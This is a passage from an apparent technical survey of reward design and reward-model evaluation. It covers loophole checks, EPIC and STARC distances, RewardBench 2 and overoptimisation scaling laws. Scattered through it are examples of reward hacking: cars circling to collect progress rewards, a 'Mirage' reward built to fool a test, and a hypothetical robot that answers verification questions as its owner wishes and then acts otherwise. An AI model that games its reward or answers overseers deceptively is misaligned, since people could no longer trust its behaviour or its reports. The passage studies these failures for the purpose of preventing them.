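One check is whether a reward function leaves out any outcome that matters. If it counts progress but not the passengers' experience, a car that brakes and accelerates violently scores as well as one that drives smoothly. Knox and colleagues listed eight things that matter in driving, including fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law and effects on people outside the car. They closely studied ten reward functions and judged that each left out at least one of the eight. This check is more subjective than the earlier ones, which rely on arithmetic. For example, one reward function penalised acceleration and travel time, and someone could argue that together these roughly cover fuel.

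Overlapping penalties can make a reward function count the same harm twice. For example, if one penalty covers collisions and another covers repair costs, the function counts damage to the car twice. Removing either penalty would leave a gap, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. The designer could instead limit the collision penalty to harm to people and other objects, and let the repair penalty cover damage to the car.

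The check for loopholes starts from bad behaviour in a trained system, such as driving in circles to collect rewards for progress, so a designer cannot complete it before training. The tester then uses arithmetic to compare the return for the bad trajectory with the return for a version that removes the bad behaviour and changes as little else as possible. If the bad trajectory scores higher, the reward function probably encourages that behaviour.

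Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip. The missing details can change which behaviour is best. For example, a system choosing between 1 point now and 2 points one step later should take the 1 point if the discount factor is below 0.5 and wait if it is above. Knox calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a reward 46 seconds away counts for 1% of its value. He recommends leaving discounting out when measuring success on tasks that end, even if the learning algorithm uses it.

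### Adjusting the rewards until the system behaves

Designers usually write a reward function, train a system with it, see what goes wrong and adjust the numbers. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done this. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate survey in which 92% of 24 experts had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

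Designers are sometimes right to change a reward function after watching a trained system. The system's behavior can teach them something about what they want, and they should then change the reward function to reflect it. They can also adjust shaping rewards freely if they keep them separate from the true objective. But they risk fitting the reward function to one learning algorithm, so that it works badly with another algorithm or after longer training.

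Booth and colleagues studied this in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. The system's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

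The researchers trained systems on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the systems avoided hunger. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and repeated the process. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Changing the algorithm itself could also have a very large effect. One reward function led to a score of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

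They also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to design a reward function and choose an algorithm within an hour. Of these participants, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most functions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

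The most common mistake, made by 83% of participants, was to rank the four conditions by how good they seemed and give each a matching number. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy was to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking looks reasonable. A system that stays by the water collects 0.3 points on most steps, while one that leaves to find food may become thirsty far from the water and lose points all the way back. The participant could have discovered this by adding up the rewards for each behavior.

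Participants tried about four reward functions each, and 97% used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone. Twenty-two participants tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm. One of them abandoned a function that scored about 138,000 with a particular algorithm for one that scored about 1,000.

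Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but their test cannot fully separate overfitting from ordinary bad choices. They discarded each participant's own algorithm and settings, so the rejected function may have been better under those too. The study covered only one simulated world and gave people only an hour. Professional designers have more time, but they usually have many more than four numbers to set and rarely have a known true objective to compare their results with.

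### Turning comparisons into a score

Checking pairs of trajectories can show that a reward function has a fault, but designers may also need to know which of two faulty reward functions is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or gambles between them, and the tester ranks the same ones by their average return under the reward function. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree.

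P is the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number that appear in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q). It is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair.

Muslimani and colleagues apply the coefficient to Knox's example of four outcomes: a successful drive, a parked car, a crash, and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Their returns are 10, 0, −50 and 4, respectively. A person would probably rank the parked car above the gamble, but the returns rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

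Ties require a longer formula:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

X is the number of pairs with equal returns where the person prefers one, and Y is the number of pairs with different returns that the person considers equal. If the designer changed the rewards so that the gamble also had a return of 0, the example would have five agreements, no disagreements and one tie in the returns. The coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. This is higher than before because the reward function no longer ranks the gamble above the parked car, though it still treats them as equally good.

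Computing the coefficient requires only a person's ranking, whereas many measures of the distance between reward functions require a true reward function. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same state.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers by asking 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and had to pick the reward function that better fitted the ranking. Each person did this under three conditions.

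| What participants saw | Picked the reward function that trained better systems | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing, though three people made no mistakes. Participants also took about twice as long as with the coefficient alone, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

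The task favoured the coefficient. Participants were told that the ranking came from an expert, but the researchers had produced it from the true objective, which they also used to decide which reward functions were better. A real expert would make mistakes and might be unsure about some pairs.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tried a harder task with real human judgements. Eleven practitioners had to set eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. All the practitioners could see the return for each clip, and six also saw the coefficient each time they changed a weight.

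Systems trained on those six participants' final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five participants without the coefficient. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The reported average and spread for the group without the coefficient match a case in which one participant's reward function worked every time and the other four never did. Designing by hand was still laborious, and participants averaged 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

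The researchers then had a program choose the weights by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient on the 148 comparisons. Systems trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 70% of the time, while those trained on the simulator's standard reward function landed there every time. Agreement with a person on a limited set of comparisons therefore does not guarantee success. Once someone has tuned the weights to raise the coefficient, a high value on the same comparisons is only weak evidence that the reward function matches the person's preferences. A careful designer would set some comparisons aside and use them only at the end.

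### Trajectories that nobody compares

All these checks depend on which trajectories the tester chooses. If the tester compares only behaviours A, B, C and D, the coefficient is 1. Including E adds four disagreements to the six agreements, so the coefficient drops to 0.2.

There are usually too many pairs of trajectories for people to compare them all. A system that makes ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible trajectories, which form 523,776 pairs. The 12 trajectories in the Hungry Thirsty study form 66 pairs. Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients based on 12 trajectories agreed fairly well with those based on 1,200, with an average correlation of 0.83, rising to 0.93 for 25 trajectories. But they collected the small and large sets in the same way, so if that method never produces behaviour like E, the larger set will miss it too.

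It helps to test a reward function on trajectories that differ in kind, because a set from one small region of possible behaviour can leave faults elsewhere undetected. One version of the test used trajectories from systems partly trained on different reward functions, so it was not done entirely on paper. Human demonstrations are another possible source, but they are unlikely to include behaviour that people would never consider.

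Knox and colleagues note that nearly all of their checks also work on reward models, since a tester can add up a model's scores without knowing how it produces them. Choosing the trajectories is harder, because a tester can't see what to try by reading a large neural network. With a formula, a tester who sees 1 point per metre next to a penalty of 0.00002 knows at once to try a crash.

Even with a simple formula, the tester has to predict what would happen along each trajectory. The average-speed proxy in the traffic simulation would correctly rank a free-flowing highway above a congested one. To find its fault, a tester would have to think of a car stopping on an on-ramp and work out that the traffic beyond it would speed up enough to outweigh the cars stuck behind it.

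## Measuring agreement between proxy and preferences on data

A person can compare perhaps a dozen trajectories by hand, but a computer can score millions of steps and measure how closely a proxy agrees with another reward function or with choices that people have already made. The tester can't just check whether the rewards are similar, because two reward functions with the same goal may assign very different numbers.

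Suppose a robot carries dishes from the hall to the kitchen. At each step, it stays where it is or moves to the other room. One designer gives it 1 point for each move into the kitchen. Another gives it 2 points for the same move and adds a hint worth 5 points for entering the kitchen and −5 for leaving it.

| Step | First designer | Second designer |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 7 |
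| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −5 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |

The robot has to leave the kitchen before it can enter again, so the hint cancels out over a round trip. The trip earns 1 point under the first designer's rewards and 7 − 5 = 2 under the second's. Over a long run, the best policy under both reward functions is to keep going back and forth. The second designer multiplied the first designer's rewards by 2 and added potential-based shaping, and neither change affects which policy is best. Yet the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.88.

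Two reward functions can also assign similar values but encode opposite goals, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. If one designer gives the robot 0.001 points for each delivery and another subtracts 0.001, the rewards are almost the same, but the two functions rank policies in opposite orders.

### EPIC step by step

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance between reward functions that ignores harmless differences. They call it EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The tester computes it in three steps:

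1. Put both reward functions into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping.
2. Choose a collection of steps, called the coverage distribution, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms on those steps.
3. Turn the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The standard form of a reward R for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

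Here γ is the discount factor, E means an average, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The tester takes the reward for a step, adds the average reward for steps that begin where that step ends, and subtracts both the average reward for steps that begin where it begins and the average reward over all steps.

In the dish-carrying robot example without discounting, the first designer's rewards average 0.5 for steps from the hall, 0 for steps from the kitchen and 0.25 overall. The standard form for moving from the hall to the kitchen is therefore 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The second designer's averages are 3.5, −2.5 and 0.5, so the standard form for the same move is 7 − 2.5 − 3.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

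| Step | First designer, standard form | Second designer, standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Stay in the kitchen | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The hint adds 5 points for entering the kitchen, but it also lowers the average for steps from the kitchen by 2.5 and raises the average for steps from the hall by 2.5, which cancels the 5 points. The second column is now exactly twice the first. Correlation ignores scale, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0.

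The distance runs from 0 for reward functions that agree perfectly to 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of √((1 − 0.98)/2) = 0.1. A correlation of 0.9 gives about 0.22, and uncorrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

EPIC can expose differences between reward functions that a tester would miss by training a robot and watching it. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the robot's reward function ranks C above B. The robot goes to A. If someone blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a small grid with a cliff. Two reward functions lead to the same route if the robot never slips, but on slippery ground one of them makes a longer, safer route worthwhile. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

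A small distance also limits regret, which is the true value people lose by following the proxy. Gleave and colleagues prove that, if a system follows the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the true reward, the regret is at most

16 × K × (typical size of the true rewards) × (distance) / (1 − γ).

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies. It is 1 if the tester sampled every step as often as the policies take it, and larger if the policies take some steps more often than the tester sampled them.

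This limit can be very loose. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, so returns lie between −100 and 100. Even if K is 1, a distance of 0.1 only guarantees that the regret is at most 160, out of a possible 200. If the tester samples all conceivable steps equally on a grid of nine squares with four actions, K could be as high as 324. I would therefore treat the theorem as a reason to prefer smaller distances, and use experiments to find out how small the distance needs to be.

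### A false goal behind a wall

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a system has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward models in several ways, using artificial data from a known true reward, and measured each model's distance from that true reward. To defeat the test, they also wrote a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal.

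The table gives each reward function's distance under three coverage distributions and the true return of systems trained on it. Systems trained on the true reward scored −5.19.

| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
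| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the four learned models, those with a small distance got good results, and the two that did best also did best in a second maze with the wall in a different place. But Mirage had the smallest distance when the tester used random or expert moves, and systems trained on it did about as badly as the worst in the table. Those tests missed the problem because an expert heads straight for the real goal and random moves rarely reach the false one. Mixing expert and random moves revealed the problem because the expert moves got around the wall and the random moves then wandered off.

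Mirage is another form of behaviour E. An EPIC distance doesn't cover steps that the tester left out, so the tester still needs some idea of where the proxy might fail. But sampling everything would bring in impossible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC's standard form for this. That form draws states independently, so it can pair a start in one room with an arrival in another building. A reward model has not been trained on such steps, so its scores for them may be inaccurate.

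### What STARC changes

Skalse and colleagues developed a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. The tester again puts both reward functions into a standard form, divides out their scale and measures how far apart they are. But the standard form also removes differences that depend only on chance.

Suppose the dish-carrying robot slips half the time when it tries to enter the kitchen. One designer gives it 10 points for arriving and 0 for slipping, and another gives it 5 points either way. An attempt is worth 5 points on average under both schemes, and the robot can't control whether it slips, so both schemes rank all policies identically. EPIC can still measure a difference between such reward functions. STARC doesn't, but the tester has to know how often the robot slips or be able to run the robot to find out.

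A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. This is the strictest sense in which a proxy can match what people want.

Its guarantee is also stronger. Let J₁ be a policy's average return under the true reward. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with policy π₂ because the proxy rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

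where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that depends on the environment and on which version of STARC the tester uses. If true returns range from 0 to 200, U is 2 and d is 0.1, the replacement can cost at most 40.

STARC's guarantee covers any two policies, so it still applies when training stops short of the best one. Gleave and colleagues' theorem for EPIC covers only the best policy for each reward function. STARC also measures the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst true returns, whereas EPIC's limit on the loss depends on the size of the rewards. If the second designer had made the hint worth 5,000 points, EPIC's limit would have been far larger, although the robot would have had no more to gain or lose.

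Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any two reward functions, there is some change of policy that doesn't lower the proxy's score but lowers J₁ by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d, where L is another positive constant. So when the STARC distance is large, someone relying on the proxy could accept a much worse policy, whereas a large EPIC distance may not carry that risk.

A comparison of 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments found that the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Measuring size differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. This is a useful improvement, but the distance is still well short of predicting regret perfectly.

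The distance can be calculated exactly only in small environments. In a simulation of a robot arm with continuous movements, the researchers had to estimate it from samples. Their estimate of the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward's opposite. These estimates ranked the rewards correctly, so a tester could use them to choose between proxies, but 0.90 on its own would be badly misleading.

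### Finding something to compare with

The tester needs a candidate for the true reward to use either measure. Researchers can write one for a simulation, but outside simulations the tester has to find a substitute.

Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a very large set of human judgements, then using it to test reward models trained on less data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is at most 0.1 from the true reward and a model is 0.05 from the stand-in, the model is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Measuring the 0.1 requires access to the true reward, if only through a limited number of expensive questions.

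When there is no stand-in, the tester can train several reward models by different methods and see which ones are close together. Gleave and colleagues argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods reached similar results. I think this is reasonable evidence if the models were also trained on different data. If they all learned from the same evaluators, and those evaluators rewarded a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, the whole cluster could share the mistake.

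### Counting the pairs a reward model gets right

Testers usually compare reward models that judge language model output directly with people's choices, rather than with a true reward. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the person picked. A model that guesses at random would have an expected accuracy of 50%.

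Most reward models learn from choices like these. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead for answer 1 gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible.

A reward model can disagree with many of the choices it learned from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) examined a small open-source reward model trained partly on 160,800 pairs of answers published by the AI company Anthropic. An earlier version, which had not seen these pairs, agreed with people on 57% of them. The later version agreed on 74% and still preferred the answer people had rejected in the other 26%. About 8% were pairs that the earlier version had ranked correctly. The abstract links the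 26% to the parts of the data where another language model also disagreed with people, but the researchers calculated the figure over the whole dataset.

Some of these disagreements may be errors in the data. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to label the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. On the pairs both got wrong, the person may have clicked the wrong answer, the two answers may have been about equally good, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a bias, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

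Revel and colleagues therefore also measured which features of a text the reward model rewarded. They labelled each text for 19 features and estimated how much each one changed the score when the others stayed the same. Harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. Eloquent writing still earned an extra 0.81 points after training. The model became more likely to disagree with people when the researchers rewrote answers in a more positive tone. Finding that tone affects the score in this way gives a tester a specific loophole to investigate.

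### RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI made pairwise accuracy a standard test with *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. RewardBench scores became less informative as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after training.

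*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original test. Each of its 1,865 prompts comes with several answers. In most of the test, the reward model has to score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. If a model has a 90% chance of ranking the right answer above any one wrong answer, and its mistakes are independent, it will rank the right answer above all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original test.

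The highest overall score in the paper was 84.1, for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Some general-purpose language models scored nearly as high when acting as judges.

| Part of the test | What the model has to recognise | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | An answer without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | An answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
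| Maths | A correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | When to comply and when to refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | An answer that stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | That several answers are equally good | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

These scores date from 2025, so newer models may do better. Researchers were still using the benchmark in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested AI judges on it. The paper left out the Ties part because it didn't suit a test in which the judge must pick one best response.

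The Ties part tests how a reward model scores several equally good answers to the same prompt, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. For example, red and green are equally good answers to "Name a color of the rainbow". The benchmark gives a reward model credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for making that gap larger than any gap between right answers. If a reward model scored red much higher than the other colors, a system trained on its scores would learn to say red every time.

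Whether a high benchmark score predicts a good system depends on how the designers use the reward model. In one simple method, best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, on tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-N sampling.

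The benchmark was a much poorer guide when the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues recommend using the recipe for a high-scoring reward model to build one from one's own language model, instead of downloading the top scorer.

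### High accuracy with a large loss

A very accurate proxy can still lead to a disaster, as the example of behaviours A to E shows. The proxy is wrong only about E, which it overrates by 15 points. If E makes up one case in a thousand and the other four behaviours are equally common, the average error is 15/1,000 = 0.015 points, and the proxy ranks about 99.7% of pairs of different behaviours correctly. Both figures improve if E makes up one case in a million. At either frequency, a system that maximises the proxy chooses E, which leaves people 9 points worse off than D would.

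So a low average error limits regret only if the tester also knows how well the data cover the possible behaviours. Suppose each of the five behaviours makes up at least one in a thousand cases in the data. D is truly worth 9 more than E, so the proxy can score E at least as high as D only if its errors on the two add up to 9 or more. The average error would then be at least 0.009, so if the tester measures a lower one, the proxy must score D above E.

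This guarantee becomes useless as the number of behaviours grows. A language model can write so many different answers that any dataset omits nearly all of them, and no measured error, however low, could rule out a bad answer among those omitted. Optimisation makes the problem worse by changing which answers the model produces. Skalse and colleagues note that a test set shows only that a reward function is accurate on similar data, and that a system optimising the reward function moves away from that data.

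Testers can reduce the problem by collecting fresh comparisons of answers from the system they are training. These can give very different results from a standard dataset. One reward model in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was 76% accurate on answers from a standard dataset but only 59% accurate on answers from the language model it was supposed to train. Fresh answers only show how the system behaves now, but it may produce different ones after more training.

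### An accurate but slow teacher

Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be nearly useless for training. Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to give answers that score above its average. If all the answers it is likely to give have almost the same score, training hardly changes the language model.

Suppose a language model gives three answers equally often, with true values of 1, 2 and 3.

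| Answer | True value | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly, and the other gets one wrong. But the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, is about 3,000 times larger for the less accurate model. Training on that model's scores quickly teaches the language model to avoid the first answer, which raises the average true value from 2 to 2.5, half of the available improvement. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. All else being equal, the accurate model's minimum time in this example is about 14 times longer.

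Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this small example, and designers usually put reward models on a common scale. But a common scale doesn't help if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the likely answers, and its scores vary widely only on answers the language model almost never gives. The spread of scores therefore depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor one for another.

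The researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model in place of people's true preferences. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of these less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward.

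After one pass, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison covered only a handful of reward models, including one the researchers had built to be both accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

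I wouldn't count slow teaching by an accurate reward model as a mismatch with people's preferences. The model still gives better answers higher scores, and a designer who notices the problem can spread out those scores or train for longer. An inaccurate model that teaches quickly is more dangerous, because the true reward may stop rising or start to fall as training continues. Razin and colleagues' result is mainly a warning against choosing a reward model by its accuracy alone. It doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice because only the top-ranked answer counts.

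### A driving test for values

All these measures need a lot of data. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask whether a tester could instead certify a robot with a few well-chosen questions. The questions would test only whether the robot's best policies are also best for the human, not everything the robot values.

Suppose a robot's reward depends on how many rooms it cleans and how many vases it breaks. The owner gives 1 point for each clean room and −3 for each broken vase. The robot gives rooms a weight of r and vases a weight of v, and the owner doesn't know either weight. In this house, the robot can face five choices, each between taking some action and doing nothing.

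| What the robot could do | Owner's score | Owner wants it? | Condition on the robot's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 room, break nothing | 1 | Yes | r > 0 |
| Clean 1 room, break 1 vase | −2 | No | r + v < 0 |
| Clean 2 rooms, break 1 vase | −1 | No | 2r + v < 0 |
| Clean 4 rooms, break 1 vase | 1 | Yes | 4r + v > 0 |
| Clean 5 rooms, break 1 vase | 2 | Yes | 5r + v > 0 |

The owner needs to ask about only two of the five choices. If the robot would refuse to break a vase to clean two rooms but would break one to clean four, then 2r + v is negative and 4r + v is positive. Subtracting the first from the second shows that r is positive, and the remaining two conditions follow. A robot that gives these two answers therefore makes all five choices as the owner would.

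Brown and colleagues generalise this method. For every situation, they require each of the human's best actions to be strictly better than every other action under the robot's reward function. Any reward function that satisfies all these conditions is aligned in that environment, and the tester can drop conditions that follow from others. The comparison is strict because a robot whose reward function rates the actions equally might behave well in the test by chance and badly afterwards.

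They prove that this kind of exact test is possible if the tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards, its estimates of how good situations are, or its preferences between trajectories. Watching the robot's actions is less informative. Even when actions can give the tester high confidence, the tester may have to observe several in every situation.

The proof also requires the robot to be rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise some reward function. That function must be a weighted sum of features that the human and the robot share. If the robot cares about something that isn't among those features, such as staying near its charger, the two questions about vases may not reveal it. Finally, the robot's answers must reflect the reward function it acts on, because a robot that answered as the owner wished and then did something else would still pass the test.

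A certificate can also fail when the robot moves to a new house. A robot with weights of 1 and −3.5 passes the test above, though it dislikes broken vases more than the owner does. If it can later clean ten rooms but would break three vases in the process, the owner would want it to go ahead, since 10 − 9 = 1. The robot's own score is 10 − 10.5 = −0.5, so it does nothing. Brown and colleagues report an initial theoretical result that could help. If the human can design the test environments, watching the robot in two of them can be enough to verify its alignment across an infinite family of environments.

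In the vase example, the owner knows exactly how many clean rooms a vase is worth. When a person can't give such a number, Brown and colleagues suggest inferring their reward function from their choices and generating the test from that. To pass, the robot has to agree with this learned reward function, so any mistake in it becomes a mistake in the test.

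## Optimising the proxy and checking the result another way

In the tests so far, someone had to choose which behaviours to examine. In a trial run, the tester instead lets the system optimise the proxy, in a simulation or on a small scale, and then examines the behaviours it finds. If the system can produce a behaviour like E, the search may well find it even though nobody thought of it.

A rising proxy score shows only that the optimisation worked. The tester also needs a held-out measure, which is a second measure of success that nobody trains the system to raise. For cars rewarded for average speed, it could be commute time. For a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores, it could be the opinion of people who read a sample of its answers. Such measures are usually too slow or expensive to use at every step of training, but a trial needs them only now and then:

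1. Score the starting system on both the proxy and the held-out measure.
2. Optimise the proxy a little and save a copy of the system.
3. Score the copy on both measures.
4. Repeat, going well beyond the point where the designers plan to stop.
5. Plot both scores against the amount of optimisation.

A gap between the proxy score and the held-out measure usually opens early, but that alone is no reason to stop. If both are still rising, the proxy score only overstates the progress, just as applicants with an exam score of 4 had an expected ability of only 2. The tester should look for the point where the held-out measure stops rising, because raising the proxy score beyond it is useless or harmful.

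### A model that plays the human

Plotting such a curve from human judgements takes many comparisons. Suppose that, compared with the starting system's answers, people prefer one copy's answers 55% of the time and a later copy's 52% of the time. To be reasonably sure that the later copy is worse, a tester would need roughly 2,200 comparisons for each copy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these choices, then optimised a language model's answers against each smaller model. At every stage, they could measure the true score, which they defined as the gold model's score.

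The researchers optimised the proxy either by best-of-n sampling, which picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n answers, or by reinforcement learning. Both methods led to what researchers call overoptimisation, in which the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

To put both methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far behaviour had moved from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For each answer the new system gives, KL takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, then averages over all its answers. If the starting model gave a certain answer once in a hundred times and the new one always gives it, KL is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers used the formula

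KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

They then defined a distance, d = √KL, and found that the gold score under best-of-n sampling closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

R is the gain over the starting model, α is how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β is how strongly the harm builds up.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL of 6.25 and about 1,400 answers per prompt. It returns to zero at d = 5. The table adds an invented proxy score of 1.2 × d because the proxy scores in the experiments rose roughly linearly with d.

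| Answers per prompt | Distance d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 6.00 | 0 |

On these numbers, best-of-n sampling is fairly forgiving. Nobody would generate 200 billion answers to one prompt, and most designers would stop before the peak to save money, because going from 100 answers to 1,400 costs 14 times as much and adds only 0.07 to the gold score.

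Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the new results well. This is better evidence than a good fit to the old data, because many curves that agree up to 1,000 answers would differ widely at 60,000.

Reinforcement learning followed a different law:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

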